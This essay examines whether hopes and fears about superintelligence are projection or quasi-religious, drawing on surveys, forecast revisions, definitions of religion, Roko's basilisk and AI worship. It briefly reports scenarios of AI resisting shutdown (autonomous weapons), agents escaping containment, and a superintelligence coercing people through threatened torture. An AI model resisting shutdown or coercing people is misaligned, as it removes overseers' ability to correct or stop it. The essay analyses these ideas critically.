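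People who take only AI's potential seriously are "technological determinists", who expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI chief executives in this group, and were surprised to find some of the industry's strongest critics there too, who concentrate on slowing improvements in capability. Both, they write, regard the bottlenecks as moot "because superintelligence is all powerful". People in the opposite quadrant take only the bottlenecks seriously and want technology to fit existing institutions. The missing quadrant is the small group of people who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

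Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly. Someone with the opposite view replies that clinical trials take years, however much AI improves drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply, and then ask how testing could become faster without becoming less safe. They want the same attention paid to institutions in dealing with risk, above all to society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence.

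The chart is an updated version of the complaint about a "separate species". It is fairer in that it identifies something specific the camps are supposed to ignore, but it is less reliable as an account of what people in those camps believe. Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as evidence of AI executives' determinism, yet the essay lists five limits on intelligence and discusses clinical trials. Amodei may well be too hopeful about how quickly intelligence will get around these obstacles, but he does not ignore them. Wanting to slow AI down also does not show that someone thinks superintelligence is all-powerful. Anyone who expects hospitals, courts and regulators to need decades to adapt has a good reason to want new capabilities to arrive later, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves write that slowing change "can buy valuable time".

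## Hopes and fears read into AI

Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares all describe AI in too much detail to fit the critics' second premise, which is that people read their existing hopes and fears into AI because it is so loosely defined. But a detailed description can still reflect the writer more than the technology. Testing for this requires tracking what happens to the descriptions as AI systems change.

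### A test for projection

Projection is usually an accusation about another person's psychology, which is easy to make but hard to check. It becomes checkable if we define it by behaviour, so that an attitude to AI is projected to the extent that it stays the same when the evidence about the technology changes.

Probability theory helps define "stays the same". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent gives it odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by how much likelier the new evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Evidence that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming raises the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. For someone who began at 99 per cent, the same evidence raises the odds from 99 to 1 to 198 to 1, or about 99.5 per cent. Both people have given the evidence the same weight, though the second person's probability has barely changed.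 Someone who began at exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

So a forecast that barely changes doesn't prove projection, and neither does indifference to a result that was equally likely either way. The test also applies only to what people expect, not to what they want. Someone who would hate to depend on machines can keep hating the idea however many new models come out, without being wrong about any of them.

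Anthropomorphism, giving human qualities to something that isn't human, is different from projection, though the two are often confused. Someone can expect AI to end disease without imagining that it has a personality, and someone else can believe that a chatbot is lonely but drop the belief after learning how chatbots work. In Cambridge Alumni Magazine's *Always on my mind*, the philosopher Stephen Cave says that people "project agency" on to tools and machines, then adds, as if it were the same point, "We anthropomorphise them." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) argues that people fear a machine that wants things, not one that only knows things. It gives the example of the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told the World Economic Forum that AI agents can "acquire the will to survive". His claim is anthropomorphic, but whether it is also projection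 depends on how he would respond if experiments found no such will.

A metaphor differs from projection because the person using it can replace it with a literal description. For example, Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" stands for millions of copies of one model. Ordinary uncertainty is easier to mistake for projection, since a person who takes both a wonderful and a terrible outcome seriously can seem to swing between moods. The difference is that uncertainty shifts as results come in.

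### Four hopes, each with its fear

The standard account of what people hope and fear from AI comes from Cave and Kanta Dihal, both then at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some of them fiction and some not, and sorted the hopes and fears into four pairs:

- **Immortality and inhumanity.** AI might let people live far longer, but they might lose their identity on the way and end up more machine than human.
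- **Ease and obsolescence.** Machines could free people from work, which would also make people redundant.
- **Gratification and alienation.** Machines that satisfy every desire could leave humans with no need of one another.
- **Dominance and uprising.** AI offers power over others, and that power might turn on its owners.

Each of the four hopes leads to the next. People want to stay alive, then to have free time, then to enjoy it, and then to be strong enough to protect what they have. Cave and Dihal argue that control links each hope to its corresponding fear.

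The last pair, dominance and uprising, shows how this works. Suppose a general wants machines that no enemy can beat. They must choose targets faster than a person could, so they can't wait for approval. They must keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links, so they can't depend on orders. They must also resist being switched off, because the enemy will try it. Each of these abilities helps the machines win but removes one of the general's means of stopping them. The same machines bring dominance if the general stays in control and an uprising if not.

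Dihal argues more generally, in a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, that hopes for AI "require the projection of humanlike qualities onto machines", and that a machine with those qualities would have the autonomy to refuse. This argument fits weapons, and perhaps artificial friends, but it fits the hope for ease and the fear of obsolescence poorly, because a machine can put people out of work without a will of its own, as the power loom did.

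The example of the general also raises a difficulty for the critics. Each step in it follows from what the weapons are for, not from the general's mood, so an engineer with no feelings about AI would reach the same two outcomes.

### Old fears and weak machines

Most powerful technologies inspire paired hopes and fears. Nuclear fission gave people power stations and bombs, and both the hope and the fear were reasonable. Cave says in the alumni magazine that "with every tech advance, we gain both power and dependence". His example is Google Maps, with which people can always find their way but have forgotten how to read the moss on a tree. Noticing both effects is not projection. So Cave and Dihal's pairs cannot establish the second premise by themselves, since a technology that could do great good and great harm would also inspire such pairs.

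People felt the same hopes and fears when computers were feeble, which strengthens the critics' case. Oxford University Press (2018) describes how newspapers greeted the early computers of Alan Turing, the British mathematician. According to one article, humans might become extinct, "victims of their own brain products". Others expected people to lose their jobs and become "moronic button-pushers" in the service of an "aristocracy of super-minds". When a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer went on show, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

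If people feared extinction before any machine posed that threat, the machines' abilities cannot have been the only source of the fear, which supports the second premise. But the reporters were writing about what such machines might lead to, and some of what they printed has held up well, though a reader could have dismissed it as fantasy along with the super-minds. Oxford University Press notes that in November 1946 they reported Turing's expectation that people would find questioning the machine no harder than questioning a person.

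The anthropologist Beth Singler studied hope at a two-day conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as suffering and death. She studied despair on the rationalist forum LessWrong, where the thought experiment Roko's basilisk had badly frightened some readers. She argues that anxiety underlies both, since people who long for a redesigned human being are unhappy with the present one. During the conference, the program AlphaGo was beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. One speaker was pleased to have won a bet about when this would happen, while someone online who had watched the games was now scared.

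AlphaGo's victory did not determine either reaction, so the difference must have come partly from the observers. But neither observer ignored the evidence, and the speaker had even bet on it. Singler's two groups are also small, and LessWrong is an odd place to look for pure despair, since its founder expects a glorious future if AI goes right.

Singler has also suggested that stories affect the technology itself. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, she says that most AI narratives are written "for and by young, white men" and that this directly influences AI researchers. If so, some hopes and fears may fit the technology because the people who built it grew up on those stories.

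### What the public expects

Cave and Dihal later tested their pairs of hopes and fears on the public with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. *Scary Robots* reports their survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK, conducted some years before ChatGPT. Respondents who had heard of AI read eight short scenarios in random order, one for each hope and fear, without labels identifying them as hopes or fears. They rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), then rated how likely it was to come true. The table gives the share of people who chose one of the three highest or three lowest scores.

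| Scenario | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Two of the four hopes worried more people than they excited. The gratification scenario described AI as "the perfect friend", always there to listen, and nearly three times as many people were concerned about it as were excited. Cave and colleagues infer that many people recognise the same scenario behind each paired hope and fear and respond "according to their predispositions, regardless of how it is framed".

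This is different from projection, though it sounds similar. A new wording adds no information about AI, so people who give the same answer to both versions are being consistent. The percentages also don't show that the same people held both expectations, since the 48 per cent who thought ease likely and the 35 per cent who thought obsolescence likely could be entirely different people.

The survey fits the idea that control matters. About 62 per cent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one 80-year-old asked who was going to listen to them. Cave and colleagues do not report whether those who felt powerless were also the most worried.

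Some of the pairs also appear when people describe their hopes and fears. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) surveyed 330 people, representative of the US population, and counted the themes in their answers. The fear of fewer jobs came up 144 times, and the hope that AI would take over repetitive tasks 65 times. People feared a decline in inventive thinking (42) and hoped for better creative thinking (18), and a few expected AI to weaken social ties (11) or strengthen them (15). The twelve fears listed do not include extinction, and the closest is AI becoming uncontrollable (49). Most of the list concerns work, medicine, misinformation and bias, which existing systems already affect, and this is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is a blank screen onto which people project their hopes and fears.

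People distinguish between losing control of AI and being destroyed by it. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated what AI might do within ten years, on scales where a negative number means they leaned towards no. They rated AI escaping human control as more likely than not (18) and the destruction of humanity as less likely than not (−20), but saw both as risks (57 and 42). Misuse by criminals scored higher than either, at 68 for both likelihood and risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared the answers of 1,100 members of the public with those of 119 AI experts and found that the two groups weigh the risks and benefits differently. The experts' knowledge or their stake in the field may explain the gap.

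A survey that repeats the same questions over several years is a better test of projection, because it can show whether attitudes change. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports one such survey from the United States. Between 2021 and 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, Americans came to see more mind in AI and to feel more threatened by it. They also became more concerned about how people should treat it. A purely projected attitude would not have changed. But the amount of press coverage also changed in those years, and people may have been responding to that.

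### Awe without understanding

Research on consumers provides some of the best evidence for projection. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) compared people's scores on tests of AI knowledge with their attitudes to AI, and found that those who knew less were generally keener to use it. Most people predict the reverse, as did all 36 executives the researchers asked at a large European insurance company.

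The reason seems to be a sense of magic. In a study of 1,006 Americans, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Another study gave 1,000 people a 17-question test of AI knowledge and asked them about magic, awe, fear and AI's abilities. The questions about fear came from Cave and Dihal's four pairs and covered whether AI will make people lose their humanity, turn against them, make them obsolete or cut them off from each other.

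On seven-point scales, a person who answered five fewer test questions correctly than another would on average score about 0.65 points higher for seeing AI as magical, 0.7 higher for awe and 0.45 higher for fear. But they would score about 0.35 points lower for how capable they think AI is at tasks such as composing a song or piloting a plane. Awe and fear both rise as knowledge falls, and neither comes from a higher opinion of what AI can do. The critics would predict this pattern if people were filling a gap in their knowledge with their own feelings.

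How magical AI seems also depends on the task. In a further experiment with 1,006 people, those who knew less about AI were keener on it only for tasks that seem to call for distinctly human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour. Those who knew more were keener on it for tasks that seem to need only qualities people share with machines, such as logic. Tully and colleagues explain that novices assume AI must have the human quality to do the job, so on this account their awe comes from anthropomorphism.

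The differences are modest, and they are between people. The comparisons don't show that anyone felt less awe after learning more about AI, which is the change that the definition of projection concerns. The study also provides little evidence about the leaders of either camp. Yudkowsky and Amodei would presumably do very well on a 17-question quiz. If knowledge reduces both awe and fear, they should feel less of each than a beginner does, but their writing gives no sign of this.

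### People who change their forecasts

A fear of AI could be pure projection and still be correct. A man who is terrified of flying will occasionally board a plane with a cracked wing, but his terror isn't evidence about the wing, because he would have felt it on any plane. Likewise, showing that a belief about AI is projected removes a reason to trust the believer, but it doesn't establish whether the belief is true.

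Some people do revise their beliefs. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who argued against equating intelligence with power, thought superintelligence was probably at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and gives the speed of its progress in mathematics as a major reason. He accepts that little evidence shows AI can ask deep mathematical questions, but argues that this matters less in AI research. His reasoning is that mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mainly want whatever makes a model train better, which a persistent search through well-defined problems can find.

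The change went against Patel's earlier position. He recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had spent a year and a half arguing that the models' poor ability to learn was limiting their usefulness.

People who worry about AI have revised their forecasts in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the safety researcher who posts as ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported that the year had not so far been the very fast one he had thought quite possible. Progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), from the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace the team had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75.

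Their forecasts then moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing newly tested models. In November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by forecasting that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the team, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

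People can change their forecasts for reasons other than new evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks many of the November revisions were people "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He also worries that some are now overreacting. If a respected report makes it acceptable to say what the data already suggested, many people will revise their forecasts at the same time.

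The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar complaint about sceptics. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago he and even his most sceptical colleagues would have said they would worry about an AI takeover only after warning signs, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or solving the most famous problems in mathematics. He thinks those signs have now appeared, and accuses some people of a "shell game" in which they name a new sign each time one appears. By the definition used here, a sceptic who does this is projecting as much as any believer.

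### What would change their minds

Most of these revisions concern when superintelligence will arrive. The critics' charge also concerns what people expect it to do, and that expectation can stay the same however often they change the date. Yudkowsky once changed his mind about the outcome, going from trying to build superintelligence to fearing it, but he did so by thinking through the argument, long before systems like today's existed to observe.

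Some forecasters have at least made predictions that can be proved wrong. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at over 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil puts it at around 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. By the end of 2027, he expects only that AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Their expectations for 2027 differ enough that one of them should have to revise his forecast within about a year.

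The safety researcher Paul Christiano has stated a different kind of condition. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, and that he wants a pause in frontier work on algorithms until security and alignment are ready. This is a condition for going on with the work, and it doesn't specify an experimental result that would lower his 50 per cent estimate.

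Boosters' claims vary just as much in how open they are to evidence. Amodei's hope that powerful AI could speed up biological discovery tenfold would look doubtful if such systems existed for some years and the rate of discovery stayed the same. Andreessen's promise to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity" has no date by which anyone could check it. Verdon puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AGI at zero or close to it, and the difference matters because, under Bayes' rule, evidence can raise a tiny probability but not a probability of zero.

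The behaviour of today's AI systems should inform both the hopes and the fears. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how much it matters that current models mostly seem "pretty nice". A doomer can argue that good behaviour from a weak system is little evidence of how a system too powerful to control would behave. A booster can treat each case of bad behaviour as a fault that engineers will fix in the next version. Either argument may be right, but someone who makes it every time, whatever the models do, is no longer treating the models' behaviour as evidence.

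## What would make a view of AI religious

Critics often call a view of AI religious because no evidence seems able to change it. Their third premise is that belief in an all-powerful AI is religious in kind, which would make it religious even if the believer revised a forecast every month. Judging that premise requires some idea of what religion is, and scholars have never agreed on one. Harrison observes in *The Pragmatics of Defining Religion in a Multi-cultural World* that few people have trouble telling a religious institution from a secular one, yet they disagree widely about what "religion" means.

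Scholars have tried to define religion by what people believe, by what the belief does for them, and by a looser set of features that religions tend to share. Each definition gives a different result for doomers and boosters.

### Belief in superhuman beings

In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed a "minimal definition" of religion as "belief in spiritual beings". He wanted it to cover peoples whom many Europeans thought too primitive to have a religion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* explains that this definition leaves out forms of Buddhism that have no gods. Later scholars therefore widened it to include impersonal powers such as karma or the Dao. The anthropologist Melford Spiro instead kept the requirement of superhuman beings and concluded that Theravada Buddhism was not a religion, which he did not consider an insult.

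Whether belief in a superintelligence counts as religious depends largely on whether religion is defined by the "supernatural", the "superhuman" or the "superempirical". Some scholars prefer "superhuman" to "supernatural", because many cultures believe in spirits that live on a particular mountain and not in another realm. A superintelligence would be superhuman by definition, but so is the chess program Stockfish at chess, and its users aren't considered religious. Kevin Schilbrack, who writes on the philosophy of religion, suggests "superempirical", for things that are not empirical and that nothing empirical has produced. This excludes nations and economies, which people create, and also AI, since engineers would build a superintelligence and it would run on physical machines.

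Religious believers usually think their god exists now, whereas doomers and boosters are predicting something nobody has built yet. Many doomers and boosters also think people could still decide not to build it.

The wider definitions fit one kind of booster well. The psychologist William James described religion as belief in an "unseen order", together with the belief that our highest good lies in adjusting ourselves to it. Verdon, the accelerationist, derives a duty to build AGI from the universe's tendency towards disorder. He moves from how the universe works to how people ought to live, as James described, although thermodynamics is ordinary physics and so isn't unseen in quite the way James meant. Yudkowsky doesn't make that move. He wants to protect people from a superintelligence rather than bring human life into harmony with it.

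### Shared rites and ultimate concerns

Other scholars define religion by its function. The sociologist Émile Durkheim, in *The Elementary Forms of the Religious Life* (1912), rejected definitions based on gods because some religions have none. He started instead from the division between the sacred and the profane. A community makes something sacred by setting it apart and surrounding it with prohibitions, as when a nation forbids people to burn its flag. Durkheim defined a religion as a system of beliefs and practices about sacred things that unites people in a single moral community, which he called a Church.

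In *Durkheim on Religion*, the sociologist Frank Elwell quotes Durkheim asking what essential difference there is between Christians celebrating the main events of Christ's life and citizens commemorating a great event in their national history. Durkheim saw none, and he thought people who worship God are unknowingly worshipping their own society.

In *Christianity and the Encounter of the World Religions* (1963), the theologian Paul Tillich defines religion as "the state of being grasped by an ultimate concern". Such a concern makes all others secondary, answers the question of what life means, and leads people to sacrifice whatever conflicts with it. Its object is usually a god, but it can also be a nation, science or an ideal society.

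Definitions this loose cover a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists writers who have treated capitalism, nationalism, Marxism, white supremacy, anti-racism and the following of celebrities as religions. Sport also qualifies under a loose reading of Durkheim. Football supporters gather on fixed days, sing the same songs, treat the club's colours with reverence and regard a player who joins the local rival as a traitor. A climate activist who gives up flying, a career and having children for the cause has an ultimate concern in Tillich's sense. But the activist's devotion has no bearing on how fast the atmosphere is warming, so calling the activist religious doesn't change the evidence about the climate.

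The political thinker Hannah Arendt rejected this way of classifying things when others used it to call communism a new religion. *High Heels as Hammers* (2023) recounts that she compared it to calling the heel of her shoe a hammer because she used it to drive nails into walls.

### "Quasi-religious" and "secular religion"

Arendt was attacking an idea that was already some years old. According to the Library of Social Science, the Protestant theologian Adolf Keller wrote in 1936 that Bolshevism had turned Marxism into a secular religion, and two years later the journalist Frederik Voigt applied the idea to National Socialism as well. *The Controversy Surrounding Political and Secular Religion* (Vazeux, 2019) describes the later dispute, in which the philosophers Eric Voegelin and Raymond Aron developed the comparison and Arendt opposed it. The phrase "secular religion" is therefore associated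 with fanaticism and mass murder, which a critic of AI companies may not intend.

"Quasi-religious" is a milder term than "pseudo-religious", which Tillich considered unfair because it suggests deliberate and deceptive imitation. He used "quasi-religion" for something that has a real but unintended resemblance to religion. Fascism and communism were his extreme cases, but he also included liberal humanism, the outlook of most Western democracies. He even thought that a scholar who studies religion from outside and professes none "nevertheless belongs to a quasi-religion". So if Tillich's definition applies to doomers and boosters, it also applies to most of their critics.

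Hao uses the word differently, to complain that neither faction could explain how its future would come about. The complaint may be a good one, but it has little to do with sacred things or ultimate concerns, and it could also apply to a business plan.

Durkheim did not think that calling something religious was a criticism. He took it as a basic principle of sociology that no human institution could last if it rested on an error and a lie. Critics who call views of AI religious borrow his way of finding religion in secular life but, unlike him, they usually assume that whatever turns out to be religious is probably mistaken.

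### A family of resemblances

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that games have no single feature in common, and that we recognise them as games because they resemble one another in overlapping ways. Many scholars now treat religion similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with five features: belief in superempirical beings or powers, ethical norms, worship, benefits for participants, and a sense of being a distinct community. Something with all five is a typical religion, and something with three is a borderline case. Something with only two is not a religion, though some would call it a quasi-religion. A stricter version requires belief in superempirical beings, which rules out nationalism however many of the other features it has.

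Whether a view of AI counts as religious depends heavily on which attributes are listed and how many are required. McBride (2015), in *The Advent of Postmodern Robotic Technoreligiosity*, borrows a longer list from the anthropologist Benson Saler, which includes souls, sacrifice, a sacred canon, pilgrimage and a doctrine of the end of the world. McBride suggests that a robot might count as religious if it had "one or more" such attributes. By that standard, a court of law would also count as religious, since it has ritual, robes and authoritative texts.

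Six features cover most of what critics have in mind when they call a view of AI religious:

- a superhuman agent, with far greater knowledge or power than people have;
- salvation or judgment, meaning a promised deliverance or a final reckoning;
- sacred texts, which followers treat as authoritative and not merely as useful;
- ritual, or set actions that people repeat for their meaning;
- a community that punishes heresy, and so does more than disagree with dissenters;
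- immunity to disproof, so that believers can fit any result into the belief.

Immunity to disproof is the only feature listed here that none of the definitions above include. Some religious groups have made predictions for specific dates, and many secular people hold views that nothing could refute. But this feature probably matters most to the critics, because it is the only one that is plainly a fault in reasoning.

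The table applies the list to five cases involving AI, with football supporters for comparison.

| Case | Superhuman agent | Salvation or judgment | Sacred texts | Ritual | Community and heresy | Immune to disproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way of the Future, a church for an AI god | Yes | Partly | None known | Partly | Partly | No |
| Belief in Roko's basilisk | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Mostly |
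| Consulting a chatbot as an oracle | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Often | No | Sometimes |
| A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| An investor who expects faster growth | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Football supporters | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### A church and a thought experiment

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded Way of the Future in 2015. He told the US tax authorities that it would be devoted to the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein recounts that Levandowski asked what else people would call something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human", though he said he did not mean a god who makes lightning or causes hurricanes.

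Levandowski's church is the clearest case of AI worship, and even here the definitions disagree. A superintelligence that people worship is close to what Tylor had in mind, but Schilbrack's definition excludes it because Levandowski expected engineers to build it. For Durkheim, the answer would depend on whether the church had a congregation. Its funds did not change between 2017 and 2021, when Levandowski closed it and gave the remaining sum, roughly $172,000, to the legal fund of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he announced a revival and said a "couple thousand people" were joining him. That is a small following for a technology so many people use, and commentators have wondered whether the original church was a joke or a way to save tax.

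Roko's basilisk is harder to classify. A user called Roko proposed it on Yudkowsky's forum, LessWrong. The argument starts from a superintelligence that aims to do as much good as possible. The sooner it exists, the more good it can do, so it has a reason to make people in the past build it faster. It cannot reach them directly, but they might be able to predict its behaviour. If they expect it to torture everyone who knew about it and did not help to build it, they may decide to help. People who never heard of the idea are safe, because a threat cannot influence someone who doesn't know about it.

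The basilisk argument has a weak point, because the AI could not change the past once it existed. Torturing people would gain it nothing, and an AI that wanted to do good would have a strong reason not to torture them. The threat works only if the AI would carry it out anyway and people in the past could foresee this, so anyone who doubts either condition can dismiss it.

Epstein calls the idea "AI hell" and sees in it the same need to convert every nonbeliever. The story strongly resembles hell, with an almighty judge and eternal punishment for people who fail to do their duty, but the resemblance is weaker on conversion. Missionaries spread their message because they think hearing it can save people, whereas in Roko's story hearing the message puts people in danger. Yudkowsky banned the topic from the forum and removed mentions of it, writing that it had caused "actual psychological damage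 to at least some readers". He was suppressing the supposed doctrine itself, so the ban differs from the suppression of heresy, though it may look similar. Epstein treats the basilisk as a larger and more influential belief community than Way of the Future, but he doesn't say how many people believe in it, and people can be frightened by an argument without belonging to a community.

### Epstein's case that tech culture works as a religion

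Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, sees these as symptoms of a wider pattern. In an essay from his book *Tech Agnostic*, he argues that computing culture "repeatedly recycles the tropes of traditional religions" because humans evolved these patterns to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future. He says people in the industry long for immortality, treat their leaders as prophets and hope to breathe life into a new being, as God did with Adam. They rarely describe any of this as theology, he adds, because religion is a dirty word in tech.

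He acknowledges an obvious objection, that many people who talk about AI gods are not entirely serious. He responds with the example of Lincoln Cannon, the leading theologian of Mormon Transhumanism, who regards the Christian resurrection of the dead and the coming singularity as "the same thing". Cannon is serious, but he is a religious man who has incorporated technology into his faith. His example doesn't show that an atheist programmer who expects AGI also has a faith.

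Epstein's explanation is also very broad. If religion is whatever helps people escape the thought of death, it can include the pursuit of money or fame, which he mentions as less ennobling ways to escape. Epstein himself trained to serve communities of atheists and agnostics as clergy serve their congregations. Those communities fit Durkheim's definition better than most AI companies do, but presumably he would not conclude that they hold their beliefs on faith.

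His essay is more persuasive about particular habits. If employees treat a founder as a prophet, they may be slow to report that the founder is wrong, and this would be a problem whether or not anyone called it religious. Interviews and internal records could show whether this happens at a given company, but a collection of striking cases cannot show how common it is.

### Asking the oracle

Far more people use chatbots than discuss the basilisk. Some users ask chatbots for guidance on every part of their lives, and a few believe that God or Satan speaks through them. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) studied the treatment of AI as divine, which they call "GPTheology", on six Reddit forums, ranging from one about the singularity to one for Christians. They searched for phrases such as "worship AI", "digital immortality" and "pray to AI", covering four themes: AI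 as a god, AI as a saviour, AI prophecies, and prayer or ritual. For each theme, they collected the top 30 posts from relevant forums and up to ten comments on each post, which left 2,051 texts after cleaning.

A language model then extracted 7,857 "religious or spiritual points" from the texts, an average of nearly four per text. A clustering program repeatedly merged similar points until 29 trees of related ideas remained. Cheres and colleagues labelled the main groups with elements of religion such as miracles, prophets and life after death. They also listed parallels, matching prompts to prayers, chatbots to oracles and the singularity to the apocalypse.

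Some users hoped to upload their minds and escape death. Others had fed old messages into an AI to simulate conversations with dead relatives, and one called this "a blessing". Christians discussed whether joining human brains to AI might produce the Antichrist.

But the method was almost certain to find religion, because Cheres and colleagues searched for religious phrases and then asked a model to find religious points in the results. The 2,051 texts therefore cannot show how common religious talk about AI is. Cheres and colleagues write that their framing "arose organically" from the discussions, which is hard to accept given how they selected the texts. Some of their search terms were not religious. They listed "I ask AI for life advice" under prayer and ritual, although people also ask their relatives for life advice. The Christians who feared the Antichrist were fitting AI into their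 existing religion rather than practising a religion of AI.

Many of the posts are also jokes. One user stays polite to chatbots so that "when the AI revolution comes, it will spare me". Another offers to serve "the AI Goddess", even to the point of death. Cheres and colleagues acknowledge the irony but still detect "genuine deference" in it. The forum posts are too short to show whether that deference is real.

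Durkheim would probably not have called the serious users religious either. He distinguished religion from magic by the presence of a Church, a community of worshippers, and someone who consults a chatbot alone doesn't belong to one. Such a user is more like a villager who wears an amulet against forest spirits, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of what Durkheim would have classed as magic. The danger for these users is that they trust the chatbot too much, for example by relying on it for medical advice, and they can do that without thinking it divine.

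### Gods and robots in the laboratory

*God-like robots* (Spatola and Urbanska, 2020) tested, in two experiments in France, whether people mentally link gods and machines, a link they might not express in forum posts.

In the first, 76 psychology students rated gods, AI, robots, humans and animals on a seven-point scale. Six questions measured positive attitudes, such as whether the student could trust the entity "to protect you and take care of you", and four measured disappointment and anger. Spatola and Urbanska then grouped the entities by how similar the answers were. The answers for AI and robots were almost alike, and were closer to those for gods than to those for humans or animals. The link between gods and machines was mostly in negative feelings. Students' anger and disappointment towards gods accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in the same feelings towards machines,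 compared with 7 per cent for positive attitudes.

The second experiment measured how quickly forty-nine people could decide whether strings of letters on a screen were real words. Some of the words were religious, such as "sanctuary", and others were neutral, such as "silhouette". Just before each string, a prime appeared for a quarter of a second between two rows of hash signs. The prime referred to gods, artificial entities or natural entities such as humans, or was an unrelated control phrase. People generally recognise a word faster when something related comes before it, as with "nurse" after "doctor".

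| Prime | Neutral words | Religious words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gods | 662 ms | 603 ms | 59 ms |
| AI and robots | 652 ms | 593 ms | 59 ms |
| Humans and animals | 653 ms | 645 ms | 8 ms |
| Control | 662 ms | 660 ms | 2 ms |

Thinking of machines sped up people's responses to religious words as much as thinking of gods did. The result is striking, but it shows an association between ideas, not a belief. Someone with no faith in medicine still thinks of "nurse" quickly after "doctor", and people who had watched many films about godlike computers might connect machines with religion without believing in either.

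The experiments have other limits, most of which Spatola and Urbanska point out. They adapted their attitude scale from one designed to measure feelings about God, so it could pick up only a narrow range of attitudes to machines. In the first experiment, 63 of the 76 students were women, the average age was 19, and none of the students knew much about AI. People may also have grouped gods with machines only because neither is "like me". Spatola and Urbanska expect the overlap to disappear in experts, who don't need ideas about gods to understand a machine, but they did not test any. The experiments therefore offer some support for the claim that laypeople draw on religious ideas when they think about AI, but no evidence about Yudkowsky, Amodei or anyone else who works on it.

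### One forecast, two lives

Most doomers and boosters make forecasts about AI; they don't worship it or consult it as an oracle. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent thinks it probably won't happen, whereas believers in the Last Judgment do not usually doubt that it will come. Extinction would also differ from a religious judgment because it would kill the people who had warned of it along with everyone else. If the researcher would lower the estimate after good news about controlling AI, then the researcher's view has few of the six listed features beyond a powerful agent and a possible disaster.

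An investor who expects AI to double the rate of economic growth has even less in common with a religious believer, because national statistics will eventually show whether growth has doubled. The investor may be greedy or wrong, but people can be either without being religious.

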